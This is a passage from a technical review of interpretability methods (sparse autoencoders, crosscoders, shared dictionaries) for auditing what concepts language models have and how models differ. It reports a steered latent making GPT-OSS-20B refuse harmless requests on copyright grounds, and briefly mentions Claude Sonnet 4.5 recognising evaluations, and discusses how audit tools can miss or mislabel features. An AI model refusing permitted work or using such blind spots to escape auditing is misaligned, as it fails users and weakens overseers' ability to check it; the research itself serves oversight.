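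Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the latents of a larger SAE contain new information by inserting them into a smaller SAE for the same model. Some reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it lacked. Others had close counterparts in the smaller SAE and worked only as replacements for them. The proportion of each kind depends on the two dictionary sizes.

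Their other experiment trained a small SAE on the latent directions of a large one. Many directions split into understandable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither the Einstein latent nor its three parts are obviously the true unit, hence the title's claim that SAE latents are not canonical. This also makes it difficult to count new concepts, because a million extra latents in a stronger model's dictionary might all be compounds of old ones.

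### Two dictionaries for the same model

Interpreting a difference between two models' dictionaries requires knowing how much dictionaries differ when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. Runs also disagreed in several layers of three models. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

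This is a severe problem for naive comparisons between models, because two SAE runs on a single model can leave more than 60% of latents unmatched. Finding that 60% of a stronger model's latents have no match in a weaker model's dictionary therefore doesn't by itself show that the stronger model has new concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to decompose activations, but that its latents should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

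*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces some of the disagreement between SAE runs to *massive activations*, a few enormous values that many language models produce in their activations. These values are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent pointing along it, or with several latents that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the extra strength that the second solution needs, so the two solutions score equally, and each run ends up with a different set of partly aligned latents.

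Each dictionary has only 38 to 106 of these latents, about 1% of the live ones, but they are concentrated among the most important. Delisle and Tan measure a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rises when they set it to zero, and they call a latent shared if some latent in the other run points in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In the five worst-affected models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents were shared, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

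They correct for this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, sharing among the 50 most important latents then rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but sharing across the whole dictionary stays about the same, at 44–68%.

Delisle and Tan's result doesn't overturn the 30% figure either, because the two percentages measure different things. Their dictionaries have only four latents for each number in the activation, or about 16,000 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they cover a different part of the network. Even by the more favorable measurements, a third to a half of the latents have no counterpart in a second run on the same model. The concern is about rare concepts, which are more likely to be among those latents than among the top 50.

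### Many latents on one curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models can arrange the days of the week around a circle. A curve or surface that represents a feature in this way is called a *feature manifold*. Each SAE latent has a single direction, so an SAE covers the circle with several latents, each active on one arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, up to several dozen. A researcher who labelled those latents would have dozens of entries for one feature.

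The worse possibility is that the mosaic uses up latents that could have gone to rare concepts. Suppose that the feature of rank $i$ occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, that the most common feature is a curve on which $n$ latents leave a loss of $n^{-\beta}$, and that every other feature is simply on or off. Leaving out constants, one more latent on the curve reduces the loss by $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the next uncovered feature, of rank $k$, reduces it by $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation makes the two gains equal:

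$$k \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on the curve soon bring little benefit, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If $\beta$ is smaller, nearly all the latents go to the curve, and the number of features found grows as a power of the dictionary's size with an exponent below 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about six times as many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

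Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this regime, because neither exponent is known for a real model. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in strength as well as in position on the curve, their SAEs stopped adding tiles early. If real features are like that, curves do little harm. Still, the possibility that real SAEs are in this regime weakens the inference from Gao and colleagues' result, because a larger model that needs more latents might have finer curves rather than more concepts.

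### The part that no latent explains

SAE latents leave part of a model's activations unexplained. Researchers sometimes call this part the dark matter of SAEs, and it could contain new concepts. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a poor measure of its size. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along one dominant direction. Outside that direction, the same SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained, and the SAEs for the other models leave at least 12%.

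*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a simple linear formula applied to the activation could predict about half of the remainder, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and more than 90% of the remainder's size. It also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle on the same passages as smaller ones. If the remainder consisted only of rare concepts that had no latent yet, a larger dictionary should capture some of them and do better on those passages.

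The half of the SAE error that the linear formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer features still to be learned, and SAEs trained on it did worse. Yet it accounted for its full share of the drop in the model's performance when reconstructions replaced activations. So the model uses some activity that adding more latents may never capture. This activity could be curved features, errors that the SAE itself introduces, or concepts in a form that no sum of directions captures. The last possibility matters most to an auditor because the model would have concepts that the dictionary can't represent, but present methods don't separate the three well.

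### Features that appear during training

The Claude dictionaries, the absorption and seed experiments, and the work on manifolds all keep the model fixed and change the dictionary. Gao and colleagues compare weaker models with stronger ones by varying model size. Studies of *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that its developers save during training, also make this comparison. A late checkpoint is a stronger descendant of an early one, which is close to the situation in the negotiation example.

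In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the unembedding matrix in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. This matrix is the last step of a language model. It has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. For the smallest model, Pythia-160M, they trained an SAE on the rows of the final checkpoint and applied it to earlier ones. It fitted the final checkpoint but failed on the early ones. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint explained between 73% and 82% of the variance, so an SAE could describe the early rows when trained on them.

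A dictionary can therefore go out of date within a single model's training. But the test applied a dictionary from the finished model to weaker, earlier checkpoints, whereas an auditor with an old dictionary would apply it to a stronger model. The test also used output weights rather than activations. Those weights start out random, so it is not very surprising that a dictionary of the finished matrix describes them poorly early in training. A direct test would take a dictionary from an early checkpoint and measure what it misses in later ones.

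Two training runs learn such different features that separate dictionaries don't reveal which features match across checkpoints. He and colleagues therefore also fitted one dictionary, a type of crosscoder, to 32 checkpoints together, which let them follow each feature as its strength changed. They sorted the features into ones that fade early, persist throughout or emerge late. Their main dictionaries for the two smaller Pythia models contain all three kinds, but nearly all features of Pythia-6.9B persist.

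A natural reading is that this is a fact about model size. The table gives some of the fits, with the share of features in each group.

| Model | Latents | Sparsity weight | Fade early | Persist | Emerge late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.3 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
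| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.3 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

At matching settings, the 1B model has more persistent features than the 160M model. But raising the sparsity weight while keeping the model fixed, in a series of runs that also changed the training loss slightly, increased the share of persistent features from 1% to 83%. He et al. warn against attributing the differences to the models alone. The choice of checkpoints also matters. When they refitted Pythia-1B without the checkpoints before step 256, the share of features that fade early fell from 24% to 0.02%.

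Evidence that doesn't rely on a dictionary is more solid. He et al. trained simple classifiers to tell from a token's row whether it belongs to one of 35 categories from WordNet, a lexical database, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy starts at chance and ends at 87%, and every category becomes recognisable by step 1,000 of 143,000. So the model does gain concepts, and it gains these in the first 1% of its training. This method mostly can't detect what the model gains in the other 99%, because a classifier needs examples that somebody has already sorted into a category.

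The model can also have a concept before its behaviour shows it. By training step 512, a classifier could predict almost without error from Pythia-6.9B's last activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance because its output weights did not yet use that information. The gap closes later in training, so it matters most for early checkpoints.

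Activations also show some concepts forming earlier than others. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, fitted a shared dictionary to activations from many checkpoints and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones following later. This is better evidence than output weights for concepts that a stronger model has and its weaker earlier version lacked. However, people could describe these features, and a feature they couldn't describe would have been hard to classify as simple or complex.

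### Comparing models of different sizes

Evidence comparing separately trained models is thinner. Liu and Deng found that 24.0% of latents have a clear meaning in terms of individual words in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 25.6% in the 9-billion-parameter version. These similar percentages are only weak evidence that the larger model's latents are no stranger than the smaller one's. Liu and Deng set their cut-offs separately for each model, at the median of one of its own layers, which by itself pulls the percentages together.

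Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used SAEs to look for features tied to particular subjects at different checkpoints and model sizes. They report that such features appear only past certain thresholds of training time and model size. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that scale brings new concepts, because the difficulties above apply here too. A small model may represent a concept that its dictionary lacks, and a concept that is more frequent in the larger model's activity is more likely to get its own latent.

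In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2025) used a model's outputs instead of a dictionary. They looked at the probabilities that a model gives to emotion words for a described situation, and at how those probabilities depend on each other. If "joy" is nearly always likely when "optimism" is, but not the other way round, then optimism belongs under joy. This gives a tree of emotions for each model. The trees resemble the emotion wheels that psychologists draw, and they are more elaborate in larger models.

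This direct comparison of weaker and stronger models shows that the stronger ones distinguish emotions more finely. They do so along human lines, which fits Olah's guess that concepts become clearer as models approach human ability. But the method supplies the emotion words in advance. If a large model tracked a state of mind that English has no word for, it would still have to spread its probability over the listed words, so its tree would look human.

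## Features found in only one of two models

Matching the latents of two separately trained dictionaries reveals little about how two models differ, because two dictionaries for a single model already disagree on a third or more of their latents. A *crosscoder* gets round this by training one dictionary on both models' activations at once. If a stronger model had a concept that a weaker model lacked, the crosscoder ought to contain a latent that only the stronger model uses. Researchers call this kind of comparison *model diffing*, after the tools programmers use to see what changed between two versions of a file. (SharedSAE, which the next section covers, also gives several models one dictionary.)

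### One dictionary for two models

Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024, and the published uses that followed mostly compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply one to models with different architectures. Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes an activation $x^A$ from one model and $x^B$ from the other, and computes a single list of latent strengths $z$. Leaving out constants,

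$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^B.$$

BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, here an average of 200 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Each latent $j$ has one strength but two directions, $d_j^A$ for rebuilding the first model's activation and $d_j^B$ for rebuilding the second's.

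The two models may split text differently, so that "1989" is one token for one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken match the pieces by their text and use the activation at the last token of each piece. This worked on more than 99% of the passages they checked.

If a latent is useful only for model A, its direction for model B should shrink towards zero length. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

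$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 marks the latent as belonging to A, near 0 as belonging to B, and near 0.5 as shared. Papers use slightly different versions of the formula, so cut-offs don't carry over from one paper to the next. With lengths of 4 and 1, the version here gives 0.8, but the one in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) gives 0.875.

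The relative norm can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), when they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder used the older penalty on total activity, which also penalises the length of each decoder direction, and most of its "chat-only" latents were suspect. To see how the penalty can cause this, suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's own strength is fixed at 1. For a true strength $g$, the decoder length $w$ that minimises $(g - w)^2 + \lambda w$ is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the two lengths are 0.7 and 0, so the relative norm is exactly 1 even though the base model also has the concept. BatchTopK has no such penalty, which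 is why most of the 2026 work uses it.

There is also an opposite bias, against learning latents for exclusive concepts. A latent for a shared concept reduces reconstruction error in both models, while a latent for an exclusive concept reduces it in only one. If the concepts have the same strength wherever they occur, an exclusive concept therefore has to be roughly twice as common to be included in the dictionary. This makes specialised concepts in a stronger model harder to find, since they would probably be rare.

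### Reserving room for the differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken's answer is the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC). It divides the latents into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A only, $I_B$ for model B only, and $I_S$ for both. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} z_j\, d_j^B \Big\rVert^2,$$

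plus a small term that revives dead latents. A latent in $I_A$ has no direction at all for model B, so its relative norm is 1 by construction, and errors in rebuilding B have no influence on it. It no longer competes with shared latents for the same places.

They tested this on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They drew 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made 102 exclusive, 51 to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed model B's concept directions through a random linear map and a shift. They then trained on 800 million pairs of activations, each a sum of a few active concepts, and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's.

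The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a design that sets aside some latents that must have the same direction in both models. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected from the bias towards shared latents, and the delay was shortest for the DFC.

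This also raised the rate of false positives. Some latents in the exclusive sets matched a shared concept, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the tradeoff is worthwhile in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether it is depends on the number of harmless features. If a set of 6,500 latents contained 50 that were truly exclusive, an auditor would have to check about 130 latents for each exclusive one.

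The researcher also chooses the size of the exclusive sets in advance. A DFC with 5% of its latents reserved for each model will have thousands of exclusive latents whether the models differ in thousands of ways or in none, because once the real differences run out, a spare latent can still reduce the error by representing something both models share. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't estimate the number of exclusive concepts. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how languages change over time, accepts a crosscoder's result only if it includes at least twice as many specific features as a null control. For model diffing, one such control would be a DFC trained on two copies of the same model, where every exclusive latent is false.

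A later test of the DFC on real models was less decisive. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 12 standard crosscoders with 36 DFCs on tool use that a model learned through reinforcement learning. The two designs had the same reconstruction error to three decimal places. Steering raised correct tool use in the target model by 32.9 percentage points with the standard design and 30.5 with the DFC. The spillover into the other model was 8.9 points with the standard design and 6.1 with the DFC, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

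### Two pairs of language models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on 100 million matched activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat conversations. They reserved 5% of the latents (about 6,550) for each model. Collecting the activations took about a day on three GPUs and training took another day on one, so researchers can repeat this kind of comparison as new models come out, at least for models of this size.

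Claude 4.1 Opus then labelled the latents and flagged the ones whose labels suggested something worrying. The researchers steered with the promising ones and kept a handful with clear effects:

| Latent | Model | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen3-8B | Defends the government's position | Discusses Tiananmen Square, which it otherwise refuses to do |
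| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Raises copyright over harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text, but mostly invents it |

In tests on 30 prompts per latent, with Claude rating the answers, steering the other model in the corresponding direction changed almost nothing. The American latent is specific to the United States. When it is amplified enough, Llama responds to a request to describe Italy by describing the United States.

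A CCP latent also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3, so this is weaker replication than finding the latent in an unrelated model would be. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political latents because of earlier work. They had not thought to look for the copyright refusal latent, so it is their best evidence that the method can find unexpected features.

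Across five DFCs with different seeds and partition sizes, the broad CCP latent appeared every time and the American one four times, while narrower latents about Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad appeared in some but not others. The standard crosscoder had one broad latent about authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th among the candidates by relative norm, so anyone who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

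The labels were a poor guide to what some of these latents do. The automatic label for the CCP latent describes text about human rights, dissent and persecuted activists. Another GPT-OSS latent is labelled as being about OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation, but strengthening it makes the model say it is ChatGPT. Both concepts are familiar, yet steering was still needed to find out what the latents did. Claude chose which latents to flag from the labels alone, so a latent with an unremarkable label and an alarming effect would probably never have been steered.

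### What the exclusivity score measures

There is no answer key for real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score* that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, which is their best attempt at a direct translation, and use it to translate a latent's direction. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and at eleven strengths. Claude rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and

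$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}.$$

In a scored sample of latents from each design, most of the DFC's exclusive latents got the top score of 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents got 1. The political and copyright latents in the table all scored 5.

A Llama latent for floating islands also got a perfect exclusivity score. Steering Llama with it produced talk of island resorts and floating restaurants, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Other latents with perfect scores concern hiking trails, winter storms, leap years, dowries and the Django web framework. Llama probably has a concept of leap years, and Qwen of hiking trails, so it is more likely that the translation failed. The linear map minimises average error, and errors on rare directions add little to that average, so a rare concept that both models have can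 easily be scored as exclusive to one.

Llama's and Qwen's exclusive sets both contain latents for hacking instructions, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and the exclusive sets of the second pair of models overlap in the same way. When prompted with such content, the models refuse in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that one model may have a single direction for something that the other spreads over several. They also note that an exclusive latent means only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart for that representation. The other model may still have the concept, as Llama does for the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

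An exclusive latent could also result from the architecture or the training method. The comparison of a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through only some of its parts) with a dense one used two small models trained on the same data, and it still found features unique to each, with more in the dense model. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) changed only how a sparse autoencoder's encoder scores its latents. On Qwen3-8B, autoencoders with the new scoring rule learned features that those with the standard rule never did, and the best single latent for a human concept classified examples correctly 81% of the time instead of 67%. A concept can therefore be missing from a dictionary because of the encoder's design, even if the model represents it.

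### Where an unfamiliar concept would be

Every latent that Jiralerspong and Bricken single out represents something people already have words for. Their procedure almost guarantees this, because the comparison of exclusivity scores kept only latents whose labels passed a test and whose steering effects Claude could recognise as a pattern. A latent for a concept that no one could describe would have failed at least one of these requirements.

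The appendix does record how many live latents in the exclusive sets had labels that failed:

| Model | Live exclusive latents | Label passed | Label failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 1,045 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 1,129 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 1,077 |

That is 4,051 latents, or 17% of the live ones. If any of these models has a concept that people lack, these latents are an obvious place to look for it. Most of them are probably mixtures or noise, and the comparison does not distinguish those from a coherent concept that is hard to put into words.

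An unfamiliar concept could also be among the latents that passed the label test. The test checked whether a latent's label could be used to tell the ten passages where the latent is most active from ten random ones, and sixteen correct out of twenty was enough. Suppose a latent tracked a distinction within contract law that no lawyer has drawn. The label "legal text about contracts" would sort the twenty passages almost perfectly, because random passages are rarely about contracts. The latent would count as interpretable and familiar, and the distinction would go unnoticed.

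The crosscoder's labels failed on ordinary concepts in one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's own checks. The researchers took three directions, found without the crosscoder, that push Llama towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. None was close to any latent, with best cosines of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. A cosine of 0.26 means that the nearest latent accounts for only about 7% of the direction's squared length. The two latents nearest the hallucination direction have labels about formal or technical writing and about corporate or legal language, so an auditor relying on the labels would have mistaken hallucination for formal writing.

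But the dictionary did contain the information, spread across several latents. The researchers averaged the ten shared latents nearest to each direction and steered Qwen with the corresponding directions in that model. Qwen then behaved much as Llama had. Both models invented Nobel Prize winners when steered with the hallucination direction, which had no entry of its own in the dictionary.

### Neither pair is a weaker and a stronger model

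Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size, but different companies trained them on different data. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the DeepSeek model and also comes from a different developer. The differences that steering tests confirmed concern politics, company policy and the model's own name. They seem to result from what each developer chose to train on or forbid, although Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where they came from. None of them seems to depend on one model being more capable than the other.

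A proper test would compare successive models from one developer, or checkpoints of one training run, as He and colleagues did with Pythia. Anthropic has used model diffing this way to track signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations during training. DFCs may not suit such comparisons, since they had trouble isolating exclusive features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models with a different method, which forces 6% of the latents to be shared and measures both the lengths of a latent's two directions and the angle between them. The angle can reveal a feature that fine-tuning kept but redirected.

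A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the relative norm to any number of models by scoring each model's share of a latent, so a latent shared evenly among $M$ models scores $1/M$ for each. A crosscoder trained on a small, a medium and a large model from one family could show whether some latents belong only to the largest. The comparison would need to control for size, since a larger model might just have more room to give a common concept its own direction.

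### Comparing answers instead of activations

Crosscoders need access to both models' activations and a lot of computation. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that need only the models' answers to the same 1,000 chat prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups the lists into hypotheses of the form "model A does X more". The other feeds the answers to a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers.

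The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When a preview release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simpler method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that tables had risen from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

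Kempf and colleagues did not test crosscoders, so their result does not directly refute Jiralerspong and Bricken's. But it suggests that crosscoders' advantage, if they have one, lies in finding differences that the models' answers don't reveal. Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square and GPT-OSS's refusal to quote song lyrics are plain from the answers, and a language model comparing answers to the right prompts would probably have found them at a fraction of the cost. Kempf and colleagues had one case of a less visible difference, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, which rarely showed in the answers, and they think that access to the model's internals might have exposed it.

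Both of their methods also have a fixed vocabulary. The simpler one can only propose differences that a language model can put into English. The autoencoder method describes both models using the dictionary of a third, Llama 3.3 70B, so a concept found in only one of the compared models would at best activate the closest Llama latent. A crosscoder can give such a concept its own latent, even if nobody manages to label it.

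## One dictionary shared by several language models

A crosscoder is a tool for finding differences between models. An auditor who wants to keep using an old vocabulary instead needs a dictionary whose latents and labels carry over to later models. To avoid training and labelling a new dictionary for every model, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models and then attached further models to it without changing its latents or labels. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of using an old list of features to interpret a new model.

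### Four models, one list of latents

The four models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, from four developers. All are base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Ognev and colleagues ran them on the same English web pages and matched the pieces of text across tokenizers much as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, giving four million matched positions.

Where a crosscoder gives each latent one strength for both models, SharedSAE computes a separate strength for each model. The encoder of model $m$ turns its activation $x^m$ into a list of 32,768 strengths:

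$$a^m = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e^m (x^m - b^m) + c^m\big).$$

To decide which latents are active, the method divides each model's list by its length, adds the lists up, and keeps the 128 latents with the largest totals:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a^m}{\lVert a^m \rVert}\Big).$$

Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from its own strengths on those 128 latents. The division matters because the size of a typical activation differs between these models by a factor of about a thousand. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division in an early test, Gemma's strengths made up 93% of the total and almost entirely determined which latents were selected.

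The four models' decoders have no directions in common. Latent 8,319, for instance, is a separate column in each of the four decoder matrices. It counts as one latent because the same text activates it in every model. Its 15 strongest activations fall on the same 15 positions in all four models, and the word at each position is "free". A label written from one model's examples therefore applies to the other three.

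Two parts of the training push the models towards this agreement. The loss includes the error of rebuilding each model's activation from every other model's strengths, after rescaling. On half the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which latents are active, so that the dictionary also works for an auditor who runs only one model.

### What sharing costs

On text held back from training, with each model selecting its latents independently, the shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately for each model. The paper's main result is that the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as the separate ones.

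Ognev and colleagues also ran the models with reconstructions in place of the real activations. They compared the resulting damage with the damage done by replacing every activation with the mean activation. The shared dictionary avoids 95.7% of the damage from mean replacement, and the separate dictionaries avoid 96.3%. But the mean activation carries no information about the text, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift, is more sensitive. It is 0.330 with the shared dictionary and 0.274 with the separate ones. For Qwen3, it is 66% higher with the shared dictionary than with the separate one.

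The models use the shared latents in similar ways. When each model's encoder independently selects 128 latents for a token, an average of 59 are common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The strength of a latent in one model has a median correlation of 0.79 with its strength in another. If researchers instead train separate dictionaries and pair the best-matching latents afterwards, the median is only about 0.43. Two dictionaries for Qwen3 alone, differing only in their random seed, reach 0.77, slightly below the shared dictionary's median across different models.

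The training rewards this agreement, so it is less impressive than it looks. Evidence that doesn't depend on how the method selects latents is weaker. Ognev and colleagues compared the geometry of the decoder directions between models and found a similarity of 0.34, versus 0.17 when they paired latents at random.

They also looked for latents that belong to only one model. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, and most of the others turned out to be shared or too rare to classify. After further checks, 24 latents (0.07% of the dictionary) responded in only one model, and for 21 of them that model was Gemma. This count is weak evidence of how many concepts are unique to one model, because the loss is biased against exclusive latents, as a standard crosscoder's is.

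### Attaching a new model

To attach a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything belonging to the original four and train only a new encoder and decoder on the same text. The original models select the active latents on half the training steps, and the new model's encoder alone selects them on the other half. Attaching a model to an original three took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU. This speed is the method's main attraction if capabilities grow too fast for auditors to rebuild their tools.

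| Attached model | Relation to the models in the dictionary | Explained variance, as a share of a dictionary trained for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Each original model in turn | Held out while the other three trained the dictionary | 97.9% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Newer model; three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions | 100.6% |
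| Hunyuan-1.8B | From Tencent, which developed none of the four | 101.0% |

When Qwen3.5-2B ran by itself, the dictionary explained 78% of the model's variance. That fell to 35% without the half of training in which the new model selects latents alone.

Shares above 100% for Hunyuan probably mean that the comparison dictionaries had not finished training, since an old vocabulary cannot suit the model better than one built for it. For the original models, the shares in the table are consistent with a comparison against dictionaries trained for eight passes over the data, which Ognev and colleagues report were still improving at that point. Measured against a fully trained separate dictionary, the share for the held-out Qwen3 is about 95%, because the shared dictionary explains 79.3% of the variance and the separate one explains 83.8%.

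Kim, Mun and Han (2026) get a similar result with a similar method in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They first map every model into a common space with a pair of small adapters, then train one sparse autoencoder there. On matched text, any two of the four models they trained it on shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. Pairs that included OLMo, which the autoencoder was not trained on, also shared about 24.

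### What a refitted decoder can hide

Attaching a new model to the shared dictionary reuses the list of latents and their labels but not the directions, because training fits a new decoder for that model. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the old labels describe what the new model represents.

In the negotiation example, the old latent's direction is $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and the stronger model's new direction is $c = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Suppose that on texts about negotiation, the stronger model's activation is $10a$ half the time and $10c$ the other half, and that the older models represent all these texts the same way. With the old direction, the dictionary explains all of $10a$ and 36% of $10c$, or 68% on average. A refitted decoder can place the "negotiation" latent halfway between the two directions, at about $(0.89, 0, 0.45)$, which raises the average to 80% by explaining 80% of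 each. The unexplained part of $10c$, which might have alerted someone, shrinks from 64% to 20%, and the latent is still labeled "negotiation" although it now mixes two concepts.

The new encoder might also reuse a rarely active old latent for something else. Ognev and colleagues partly checked for this and found that Qwen3.5's strengths on the shared latents have a median correlation of 0.78 with the original models' strengths. This rules out wholesale reassignment, but a median would not reveal a few hundred latents that had changed their meaning.

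Methods that refit less do worse. In one comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a linear map from the new model's activations to Qwen3's, used Qwen3's existing encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. For Gemma, this explained only 69% as much variance as a separate dictionary did, and for Qwen3.5 only 67%. Some of the shortfall may come from content that Qwen3's dictionary lacks, and some surely comes from errors in the two maps, but the experiment can't separate them.

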